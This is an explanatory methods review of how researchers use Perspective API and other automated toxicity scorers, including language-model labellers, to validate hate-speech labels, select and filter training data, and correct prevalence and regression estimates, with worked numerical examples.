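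Arhin and colleagues report that their new labels agreed more with the two scorers than the original labels did on all three datasets, and they take this as support for giving each post several labels. The figures for Perspective don't support this claim. On Jigsaw's data, the original labels agreed with Perspective most, and on SBIC, only the strict new labels agreed with it more than the originals did. There may still be a good case for several labels, but agreement with Perspective is weak evidence for it.

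The high percentages for Jigsaw's data also mean little. Under the strict labels, 96 of those 100 posts were normal, so a scorer that flagged nothing would have agreed with 96% of the labels, while Perspective agreed with 91%.

### Finding mistakes in individual labels

Scores are more useful for deciding which labels people should check again. Suppose annotators label 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. They miss 10% of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. A scorer misses 40% and wrongly flags 5%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'.

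The annotators label 10 hateful posts as harmless, and the scorer flags 6 of them. They correctly label another 882 posts as harmless, and the scorer flags about 44 of those. The scorer therefore flags about 50 posts labeled harmless, and 6 of those labels (12%) are wrong. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Human label | Scorer | Posts | Wrong human labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
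| Harmless | Flags | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Harmless | Does not flag | 842 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Hateful | Does not flag | 53 | 17 | 32% |
| Hateful | Flags | 55 | 1 | 2% |

Overall, 1.1% of "harmless" labels are wrong, and disputed ones are about eleven times as likely to be wrong. For "hateful" labels, the error rate is 17% overall and 32% among disputed ones.

If people relabelled the 103 disputed posts without making new mistakes, they would correct 23 of the 28 wrong labels. A random sample of 103 posts would contain about three wrong labels. Replacing the disputed labels with the scorer's would also correct those 23, but it would make 80 correct labels wrong, raising the total number of wrong labels from 28 to 85. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to have people label a post again, but not to replace their label with the scorer's.

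In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, two researchers reread a sample of Perspective's apparent errors and agreed with the dataset's original label about three quarters of the time.

Many of the posts with the largest gaps between score and label may contain friendly swearing, as in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, so they aren't necessarily the best ones to check first. A researcher looking for missed hate speech would waste less time on such posts by using the Identity Attack score instead of Toxicity.

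In other cases, the label and the score disagree but can both be right. *Not All Asians are the Same* (2022), a study of anti-Asian racism on social media, lists tweets that scored high for toxicity but weren't toxic towards the ethnic group in the search term. If the annotators' task was to find attacks on that group, such a tweet should keep its "not hateful" label.

The people who relabel the posts should not see the score or the old label. The researcher should also mix in undisputed posts, because people who know that every post is disputed may change labels too readily.

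### Mistakes that people and the scorer share

The example above assumes that the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. With implicit hate speech, they are probably related, because both the scorer and the annotators can miss a post without slurs or open abuse.

Suppose 30 of the 100 hateful posts are implicit and 70 are open. The annotators miss 9 of the implicit posts and 1 of the open ones, while the scorer misses 27 of the implicit posts and 13 of the open ones. Overall, the annotators still miss 10% and the scorer 40%. But the scorer now flags only about 2 of the 10 posts that the annotators missed, instead of 6, so the share of disputed "harmless" labels that are wrong falls from 12% to under 4%.

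The other eight missed posts are among the roughly 846 that the annotators and the scorer both classify as harmless. A researcher who relabelled only the disputed posts would conclude that the annotators had missed about 2% of the hate speech, when they had actually missed 10%.

Shared false alarms cause the opposite problem. The annotators in the example wrongly flag 18 harmless posts. If these posts contain reclaimed slurs or dialect that also tend to get high abuse scores, the scorer might flag half of them instead of 5%. Then about one in seven of the "hateful" labels that the scorer appears to confirm would be wrong.

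Perspective could easily make the same mistakes as new annotators, since similar people labeled its training data. The coded antisemitic comment that Mihaljević and Steffen found in Jigsaw's data shows that even a large panel can miss this kind of message. A model trained on such ratings may also give the comment a low score, which would then seem to confirm that it is harmless.

Finding mistakes that the annotators and the scorer share requires people who are likely to notice them, such as experts or members of the targeted groups. These reviewers should read some of the posts that both the annotators and the scorer treated as harmless. A random sample of 200 of those 846 posts would include only about two of the eight shared mistakes, so it is better to choose posts that mention a group but score low.

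### Annotators whose ratings resemble the scores

Annotators' beliefs also affect how closely their ratings follow Perspective's scores. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 173 Americans rated 571 posts for offensiveness and racism. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, such as whether discrimination was still a problem.

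Sap and colleagues then divided the participants by each belief or characteristic and correlated each half's ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the correlation between racism ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.29 among people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 among those who scored low. Sap and colleagues concluded that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts similarly to people with more racist beliefs.

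The evidence for this is thin. The published p-value for the difference is 0.056, but the posts had only about 630 ratings, and a standard two-sided test on that number would give about 0.11. The study made 20 such comparisons for anti-Black posts. Chance alone would produce about two p-values below 0.1, and this was the only one.

Even a solid difference in correlation wouldn't show that Perspective's scores were too low, because subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The people who scored low on racist beliefs may also have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as highly racist, which would leave little variation in their ratings for Perspective's scores to correlate with. Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot.

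Their results for posts in African American English are stronger. Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with racism ratings of these posts when the raters were women (a difference of 0.22, p < 0.001) or cared more about "correct" English (0.14, p = 0.003). Of the study's 80 comparisons, 13 had p-values below 0.05, and about four would be expected by chance. The comparisons overlap, but the scores probably fit some people's ratings better than others'.

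Researchers who remove annotators because their labels differ from Perspective's may remove careless people, but they may also remove people who have different beliefs or know a dialect better. This could change the results considerably. In a larger panel of 641 people, Sap and colleagues found that those with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Test questions with clear answers are a safer way to find careless annotators.

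### Agreement between scorers

Some researchers support Perspective's scores by showing that another scorer gives similar results. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), a study of chatbots that give toxic replies, compared Perspective with ToxicBert, a model from the Detoxify project. The two agreed on whether a text was toxic in 96.1% of cases.

Three of the researchers also labelled 950 sentences from the chatbot conversations. Perspective had a precision of 0.53, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.58 against their majority vote. ToxicBert did slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.52. Perspective missed, for example, a chatbot's statement that it didn't know a single successful Black person.

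Perspective's 96.1% agreement with ToxicBert can't be compared directly with its 0.58 against human labels, because the first is raw agreement and the second is F1. Si and colleagues report 92.9% pairwise agreement and a kappa of 0.63. If both figures describe the human labellers, about 11% of the sentences were toxic, and Perspective would have agreed with the human majority on about 90% of them all, a kappa of 0.52. If the 96.1% applies to the same sentences, Perspective's kappa with ToxicBert would be about 0.84. The two scorers agreed with each other much more than Perspective agreed with people, but the gap is smaller than the published figures suggest.

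Perspective and Detoxify could be expected to agree because they learned from similar comments. According to Arhin and colleagues, one version of Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia comments and another on Jigsaw's larger public dataset. Perspective was trained on both kinds of comment, so the two tools may share many errors. Si and colleagues considered Perspective accurate enough for their evaluation, but the test of this is the comparison with human labels, which gives only moderate support.

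In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify on American political tweets, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. If two scorers' errors were unrelated, the correlation between them would be the product of each one's correlation with the truth. If Perspective and Detoxify were also equally correlated with the truth, a correlation of 0.85 between them would mean that each had a correlation of about 0.92 with the truth.

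This is implausibly high for hate speech, since Toxicity's correlation with the human hate score was 0.66 in the study by Kennedy and colleagues. Two scorers that accurate, with unrelated errors, would have a correlation of only 0.43 with each other. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, but it suggests that much of the agreement between Perspective and Detoxify comes from what they have in common besides accuracy.

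Comparing scorers is useful for checking whether a result depends on the choice of scorer. Habibi and colleagues studied how removing toxic tweets changes what people discuss online, and their conclusion held with all three scorers, so it doesn't depend on choosing Perspective over the other two. But agreement between the scorers doesn't show that people would find the removed tweets toxic, and a human label isn't more likely to be wrong because two related scorers both disagree with it.

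### Conditions for each use

Comparing scores with labels across a whole dataset is sound if the annotators didn't see the scores and the researcher didn't use scores to choose the posts, or corrected for doing so. The comparison is more convincing if the researcher states the expected result in advance and tests whether posts labeled hateful score higher than those labeled merely offensive. Comparing hateful posts with polite ones wouldn't reveal whether annotators had confused hatefulness with rudeness. If the expected result doesn't appear, the researcher should check the data file, the guidelines and the choice of attribute before blaming the annotators.

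Using scores to find individual labelling mistakes is sound if people make the final decision and also relabel some undisputed posts. The researcher shouldn't then use the corrected labels to measure the same scorer's accuracy, because it shares most of the mistakes that remain. In the example with implicit hate speech, if every disputed post were relabelled correctly, the scorer's measured recall would be 66%, although its true recall is 60%.

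Overruling annotators reduces errors only if more than half of the disputed labels are wrong. For a disputed "harmless" label, if mistakes are independent,

odds of being wrong = (wrong "harmless" labels / correct ones) × (scorer's recall / its false positive rate).

In the first example, the odds are (10 / 882) × (0.60 / 0.05), or 0.136, which is equivalent to the 12% probability in the table. Even with Perspective's recall of 79.1% and false positive rate of 3.3% on Civil Comments, its best result in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, only 21% of the disputed "harmless" labels would be wrong. For disputed "hateful" labels, the figure would be 48%, so overruling them would be correct only about half the time.

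Overruling "hateful" labels can correct more labels than it spoils when hate speech is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were hateful, the annotators in the first example would correctly flag 9 posts and wrongly flag about 20. The original scorer's results would conflict with about 22 of these 29 labels, and 84% of those 22 would be wrong. But overruling them would also remove the correct label from about 4 of the 9 hateful posts that the annotators had found. With only 29 "hateful" labels to check, having people reread all of the flagged posts is better.

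## Using scores to select, label and filter training data

Researchers also use Perspective's scores to build new models. They use the scores to choose posts for annotators, to replace human labels, as inputs to a classifier, or to remove high-scoring text from a language model's training data. These uses save labour but can pass Perspective's mistakes on to the new model. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by how they used Perspective, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models.

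### Choosing posts for humans to label

Random posts contain little hate speech, so many researchers score a large collection and send only the high-scoring posts to annotators.

Suppose a collection of 100,000 posts has 600 openly hateful posts, 400 implicitly hateful ones and 99,000 harmless ones. A scorer flags 80% of the openly hateful posts, 10% of the implicitly hateful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Annotators then label the 2,500 flagged posts (480 + 40 + 1,980), of which 21% are hateful, compared with 1% of the collection. They would have to label about 52,000 randomly chosen posts to find the same number of hateful ones. But the implicit share of hate speech falls from 40% in the collection to 8% in the flagged posts.

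This sample contains few implicit posts for a classifier to train on. Suppose the trained classifier finds 90% of the open posts and 30% of the implicit ones, and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless posts that the scorer had flagged and 1% of the other harmless posts.

| | Tested on selected posts | Tested on the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 66% |
| Precision | 53% | 33% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

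A researcher who set aside some of the 2,500 posts as a test set would report only the figures for selected posts. The real gap would probably be wider, because open hate speech that the scorer missed is likely to be harder for the classifier to detect too.

The remedy is to label some random posts as well. If annotators label 2,500 of the 97,500 posts that the scorer rejected, they will find about 12 hateful ones. Each represents 39 rejected posts, so selection left out an estimated 470 hateful posts, with a plausible range of 240 to 820. Twelve posts add little to the training data, but they show that the scorer missed about half of the hate speech, which labels on flagged posts alone cannot show.

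In *Hate Lingo*, ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) used Perspective to collect hateful tweets aimed at individuals. They took terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate terms, dropped ambiguous ones such as "pancake", and searched for the rest in a 1% sample of public tweets from January 2016 to July 2017. Some of the matches condemned hate speech. To filter these out, they set thresholds of 0.8 on Toxicity and 0.5 on Attack on Commenter, an attribute based on New York Times moderation. They also required each tweet to mention another account and contain a word such as "you". This left 28,318 tweets.

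Crowd workers then judged a sample of 2,000 tweets from the finished datasets. They confirmed 97.8% of the tweets against individuals as hate speech, and 95.6% of the tweets against groups. The 95.6% is weak evidence about Perspective, because most of the tweets against groups came from older datasets, such as Waseem and Hovy's. The 97.8% covers tweets that Perspective helped select, but all of those had already matched a Hatebase term. Both figures measure precision, and recall is unknown because nobody labelled the rejected tweets.

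The filter may also explain part of one of the study's findings. ElSherief and colleagues report that hate speech against individuals is angrier and more informal than hate speech against groups, but they had used Perspective to remove the milder tweets against individuals and left most of the tweets against groups unfiltered.

### Scores in place of human labels

Researchers can label text by score simply by setting a threshold. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored sentences from a large collection of English web text and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. It split each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first halves became prompts for a language model to continue. Prompts with a Toxicity score above 0.5 counted as toxic, which gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Human labels for 100,000 sentences would have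 cost $140,000 at the $1.40 per comment that Kennedy and colleagues paid their workers.

Three of the researchers checked Perspective against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early language model. The correlation between their judgements and its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. With only 100 GPT-2 texts, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The GPT-2 result matters more because the dataset exists to test language models, which continue each prompt 25 times and have their continuations scored by Perspective.

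One of the two main measures is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. This measure magnifies false alarms. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic and Perspective wrongly flags 2% of its continuations, independently of one another. The measure would still be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Gehman and colleagues report 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Much of that may be real toxicity, but finding out how much requires human labels on a sample of the flagged continuations. A later version of Perspective also changed the labels on thousands of the prompts.

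### When the same tool labels and grades

If developers use Perspective both to label the training data and to test the model, a model that reproduces all of Perspective's decisions, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test posts are hateful, and a scorer flags 60 of them and 45 harmless posts. One classifier reproduces the scorer's decisions exactly. Another flags 90 of the hateful posts and 18 harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's. Tested against the scorer's labels, the first classifier gets 100% and the second about 90%, although the first is correct on 915 posts and the second on 972.

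| | F1 against the scorer's labels | F1 against correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the scorer | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Better classifier | 0.52 | 0.87 |

Grading by the scorer ranks the two in the wrong order. A researcher who kept raising a model's result on this measure would make it worse at finding hate speech.

If a scorer labelled a model's training data, testing the model on human labels avoids grading it with the same scorer. If human labels for the whole test set are too expensive, people can label a sample and a different scorer can grade the rest. Detoxify is too closely related to Perspective to be the second scorer when Perspective labelled the training data.

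Hartmann and colleagues describe this circle and give a method called DExperts as an example, but the original paper doesn't quite fit. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer a language model with two others, an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. If the three models give a possible next word the probabilities *P*, *P*⁺ and *P*⁻, the method makes its new probability proportional to

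*P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)^*α*.

The main tests used *α* = 2, which cuts a word's weight to a quarter if the word is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert.

Liu and colleagues took their training labels from the human raters of Civil Comments, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic and as harmless if none did. They used Perspective to select training text only for a rival method, which was trained on the least toxic 2% of a web collection. However, they also used Perspective to score the results. Because Perspective was trained on ratings from similar people, its scores were related to the training labels, even though it hadn't produced them.

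The share of prompts with at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 52% to 13%. Human raters, who compared single continuations, chose the DExperts text as less toxic only about 10 percentage points more often than they chose GPT-2's. The human ratings support the method, but the two measures are too different to show whether Perspective exaggerated the improvement. If all prompts were equally risky, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that only about 3% of single continuations were toxic, and 13% would mean about 0.5%. Most of the pairs that raters compared would then contain no toxic text.

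### Labels from language models

More recent studies have taken training labels from large language models, which can follow a written definition of hate speech. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* compares model and human labels of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28. Crowd workers labelled 3,800 training comments, one worker per comment, for $316. Another 1,200 comments, each labelled by three to six workers, were reserved for development and testing.

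The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels. On the human-labelled test comments, three of the four did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels, with a macro F1 of 0.75 to 0.77 instead of 0.73 to 0.74. The fourth did slightly worse. Much of the advantage came from having more labels. When both sets covered the same 3,800 comments, only one classifier did clearly better with GPT-5.2's labels, and the others did about equally well with either set.

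GPT-5.2 labelled too many comments about border control as hostile, at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when wrong. They were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderator who checked only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the errors.

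Testing on human labels avoided circular evaluation, but the test comments were not a random sample. The researchers used GPT-5.2 with a simpler prompt to raise the share of hostile comments sent to annotators. The annotators confirmed only 49% of its "hostile" labels. The comparison between training labels is therefore more trustworthy than the F1 values, which may not hold for ordinary comments.

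Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested how to combine the two kinds of label. They trained BERT, a small language model, on one of the Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain datasets and tested it on another.

| Further training on the new dataset | Mean AUC over six pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| BERT's own confident labels | 0.647 |
| Confident labels from Llama 3, a larger model | 0.861 |
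| Model-made labels plus 2,000 human labels | 0.914 |

BERT got worse when it was trained on its own labels, which repeated its mistakes. Llama 3's labels helped a great deal, and a combined method needed only 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the pair, to beat the best method that used none. The AUC of 0.914 is slightly optimistic because Shubeli and colleagues picked the best combination for each pair by its test result. They also left out many posts in the Davidson and HateXplain data that were offensive but not hateful. Such posts are a major source of false alarms on Twitter, so the AUC on ordinary tweets would probably be lower.

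Both studies also tried to choose the most informative posts for human labelling, such as those with the least certain model predictions. This did not reliably beat random selection in the TikTok study, and Shubeli and colleagues found that the selection rule mattered less than combining the two kinds of label. Spending part of the labelling budget on random posts therefore does little harm to training, and those posts are also useful for testing.

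Language-model labels are no substitute for human labels in the test set. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of 7,838 human labels on machine-written texts. Of its 1,066 mismatches, 748 were harmless texts that it labeled hateful. A classifier that had learned to flag too many texts as hateful could look accurate if it were tested against GPT-5-mini's labels.

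### Scores as inputs to a classifier

Another classifier can also use Perspective's scores as its input. For each text, it receives a handful of numbers, such as 0.8 for Toxicity and 0.1 for Threat, and learns from human labels which combinations indicate hate speech. This takes fewer labelled examples than learning from thousands of possible words, and the scores mean roughly the same thing in every dataset.

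However, the classifier can't recover information that the scores leave out. If a polite stereotype and a harmless remark have the same scores, it can't learn to tell them apart. It also can't classify new texts once Perspective closes.

*Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* tested this with nine scores, including Spam and Obscene. The researchers trained six types of classifier on the Davidson tweets and tested them on TweetBLM, a set of 9,165 tweets of which 34% are hateful. Because hate speech is rare in the Davidson tweets, they balanced the training data with SMOTE, a method that invents extra examples of the rarer class. It takes the scores *x* of one example and the scores *x*′ of a similar one, and creates a new example between them:

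*x*\* = *x* + *u*(*x*′ − *x*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1.

Balancing raised recall and F1 for all six classifiers, but precision for only three. The comparison was between balanced and unbalanced scores, so it shows that balancing helped but doesn't show that Perspective's scores are good inputs. A classifier trained on data in which hate speech is rare flags too few tweets when a third of the test tweets are hateful, and lowering its threshold might have helped as much as balancing.

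The paper's statistics suggest that the scores contain limited information about the labels. Its analysis of variance for TweetBLM implies that the nine scores together explain about 16% of the variation in the labels. The table for the Davidson tweets repeats the TweetBLM sums of squares and F values, which must be a copying error, so it provides no evidence about which scores matter for those tweets.

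A fair test of whether the scores add anything is to train one classifier on the text alone and another on the text and the scores, then compare them on human-labelled posts from a new source.

### Removing text from a training corpus

Developers train large language models on far more text than people could read, so to make a model less likely to write toxic text, they can score every document and delete those above a threshold. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) did this with C4, a collection of web pages, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the remaining documents. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

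These thresholds are very strict. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so even at a threshold of 0.2, about 96% of the deleted documents scored below 0.5. Most of them were probably harmless.

Filtering the training data with Perspective reduced toxicity. At the strictest threshold, the chance that a model produced at least one toxic text in 25 without a prompt fell from 16% to 4%. This test was circular, since Perspective also scored the output, and Welbl and colleagues say they filtered with it because it best matched the automatic evaluation. But they also had people rate 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. The improvement was real, as average human ratings of toxicity fell along with the scores.

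After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the output of the most heavily filtered model, 30% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

A lower base rate of toxic text would explain part of this. If Perspective flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, 82% of the texts it flags are toxic when 10% of a model's texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts that 10% to 1%, only 29% of flagged texts are toxic. Perspective therefore becomes less useful for measuring further progress as detoxification succeeds, and developers who keep pushing the scores down may mainly be removing harmless mentions of gay people.

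Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strictest threshold, it did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50% to 35%. Prediction worsened more on text about women than on text about men, and more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic categories, it worsened most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

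In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar harm with other methods. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. When crowd workers compared continuations, the detoxified models also went off topic more often after prompts in African American English.

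Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' study as evidence about filtering with Perspective. But Xu and colleagues detoxified their models with human labels from Civil Comments and used Perspective only to sort the test tweets, so their study shows that biased human labels can do this kind of harm. The direct evidence about Perspective's scores is the uneven damage that Welbl and colleagues measured.

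Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the loss of general ability from toxicity filtering. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, then trained them further on each question-answering task before testing them. One version used an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

| Documents removed | Data left | Change in question answering |
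|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Having less text may explain some of the loss, but not all of it, because the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 threshold and still improved the results. The heavily filtered models generated the least toxic text by Perspective's scores but were the worst at recognising toxic text. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every dataset tested, including SBIC and ToxiGen. A heavily filtered model may therefore be a poor starting point for a hate speech detector.

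The same threshold can remove very different shares of a dataset. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data at a threshold of 0.5, but Welbl and colleagues reported that 0.6% of C4 documents scored that high. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that included pages with words from a list of obscenities, and the standard version excludes those pages. This may explain some of the gap, as may differences in how the teams scored long documents. Papers on filtering should report the share of text removed as well as the threshold.

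Developers can instead keep toxic text in the training data and control the model later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, up to 25% of the data. The added posts made the models write more toxic text but also recognise it better. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, those trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text wrote less toxic text than those trained on C4 alone. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the best proportion for a large commercial model could be quite different.

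Developers who filter can check what they are losing by having people read a random sample of the deleted documents, plus extra samples that mention minority groups or use a minority dialect. If most of the deleted documents are harmless, the threshold is too low. Developers can also train a second model after deleting the same amount of text at random, which would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of having less data. Human raters should then judge a sample of the text that both models generate, including some that Perspective scored low.

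## Correcting results when scores stand in for human labels

Most posts in a large study never get a human label. Researchers instead count the posts that Perspective flags, or use the flags in a regression, and report the result as a finding about hate speech. Perspective's errors therefore affect the result. If humans label a small random sample of the posts, researchers can estimate how much these errors bias the result and correct for it.

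### Why a larger collection does not help

In the earlier example of ordinary posts, 0.7% were hateful and the scorer flagged 3.83%. A researcher who used the flagged share as the share of hate speech would report more than five times the true figure. The 95% interval around 3.83% is about ±0.27 percentage points with 20,000 posts and ±0.01 with 20 million, and neither interval includes 0.7%. Adding posts reduces chance variation but does not change the scorer's error rates.

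High accuracy does not prevent this. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Correcting a prevalence estimate

The flagged posts are the hateful ones that the scorer catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If the researcher knows both error rates, the true share follows from the flagged share:

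true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

With 3.83% flagged, a recall of 79.1% and a false positive rate of 3.3%, the corrected estimate is 0.0053 / 0.758, or 0.70%. If the false positive rate is 3.8%, the estimate falls to about 0.04%, and if it is 2.8%, the estimate rises to 1.35%. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 79.1% to 60% raises the estimate only to 0.93%.

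The false positive rate is hard to measure this precisely. If annotators label 1,000 harmless posts and the scorer flagged 33 of them, the true rate could be between 2.4% and 4.6%, and the corrected share of hate speech between zero and 1.9%. To estimate that share to within 0.2 percentage points, they would have to label more than 50,000 harmless posts. They could get the same precision without a scorer by labelling about 6,700 random posts and counting the hateful ones.

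This correction is therefore useful mainly where hate speech is common. Error rates from another dataset cannot replace new labels, because the rates could easily differ by half a percentage point between datasets.

### Random errors and errors related to the question

Many studies compare groups or periods and do not need the exact share of hateful posts. If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, scoring errors multiply the difference between the groups' shares by recall minus the false positive rate, here 0.758. Suppose 1% of posts in one group and 2% in another are hateful. The scorer flags 4.1% and 4.8%, so the flagged share is less than a fifth higher in the second group, although the true share is twice as high.

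Scoring errors that are related to the variable under study can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful in both groups, but one group writes in a dialect that raises the false positive rate from 3.3% to 5.3%. The scorer then flags 6.0% of that group's posts and 4.1% of the other's. This false difference is barely statistically significant with 1,000 posts per group, but looks beyond doubt with 100,000. Applying the prevalence correction with the same pair of error rates for both groups widens the gap from 2.0 to 2.6 points, because the correction divides it by 0.758.

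Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found this in real data. They had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies according to the crowd raters' labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. The rise appeared mostly because Haiku tended to flag harmless comments containing the word "you", which is more common deep in a thread. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased this false rise to 2.02 points per level. Detoxify, which they used as a stand-in for Perspective, showed no such rise.

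### A check of Perspective in a regression

In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) scored 448,000 Civil Comments posts with Perspective in November 2022 and ran the same regressions with Perspective's labels and with the human ones. The regressions with Perspective's labels missed a direct relationship between the likes a post received and whether it revealed a racial or ethnic identity. They also showed a small negative effect of likes on toxicity that did not appear with human labels.

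TeBlunthuis and colleagues call Perspective very accurate here, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. The F1 is probably an average over toxic and harmless comments, in which case the F1 for toxic comments alone was about 0.63. If the 0.79 were for toxic comments alone, 92% accuracy would mean that Perspective correctly flagged about 15% of all comments as toxic, but only 7.6% of the comments in Yue and Vance's larger selection were toxic. The identity variable records which identities Jigsaw's raters marked as mentioned in a comment, which need not be the writer's own.

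The example still shows that errors can correlate with a variable of interest. Perspective wrongly flagged comments more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. The false effect of likes was small, and a study of a few thousand comments would probably have missed it.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that even random scoring errors can exaggerate an effect in a logistic regression or a regression with several explanatory variables. Many researchers assume that errors can only hide an effect, which is true of random errors in a linear regression with one explanatory variable but not in general. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

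### Adding a human-labelled sample

A safer correction measures the error in the result directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average prediction for the whole collection and add the average gap between human label and prediction in a random sample:

estimate = mean prediction over all texts + mean of (human label − prediction) in the sample.

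Suppose the scorer flags 3.83% of a million posts, and annotators label a random 2,000 of them and find 14 hateful posts, or 0.70%. The scorer had flagged 77 of the same 2,000, or 3.85%, and 11 of those 77 were hateful. To correct the scorer's overall rate, add the difference between the annotators' rate and the scorer's rate in the sample, which gives 3.83 + (0.70 − 3.85), or 0.68%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the scorer is, because a random sample contains, on average, the scorer's mistakes in the same proportions as the whole collection.

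The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²(gap) / *n* + *s*²(prediction) / *N*),

where *n* is the number of labelled texts, *N* is the size of the collection and *s*² is a variance. In the example this gives ±0.80 points. Counting the 14 hateful posts and ignoring the scorer gives ±0.37. The scores have made the estimate less precise, because the scorer's 66 false alarms in the sample add more variation than the 14 hateful posts do.

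A tuning weight fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher multiplies every prediction by a constant, and the estimate stays unbiased for any constant fixed in advance. The best constant here is about 0.14, close to the share of flagged posts that are hateful. With it, the interval is ±0.35, hardly narrower than with human labels alone. Where half the posts are hateful, the same scorer narrows the interval by a third even without tuning, a bigger improvement than doubling the number of labels would give.

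### Choosing which posts to label

When hate speech is rare, a researcher can get a more precise estimate by labelling flagged posts at a higher rate than others. With the same 2,000 labels, the best split is about 530 flagged posts and 1,470 unflagged ones. After weighting, the interval is about ±0.22 points. Random sampling would need about 5,400 labels to match it. The interval is approximate because annotators would find only about two hateful posts among the 1,470 unflagged posts.

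Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, allows for unequal sampling and extends to regressions. A model first predicts each text's human label from the score and other variables. The researcher then replaces the label with

*g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is the prediction, *Y* is the human label (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless), *π* is the text's known chance of being chosen for labelling, and *R* is 1 if annotators labelled it and 0 if not.

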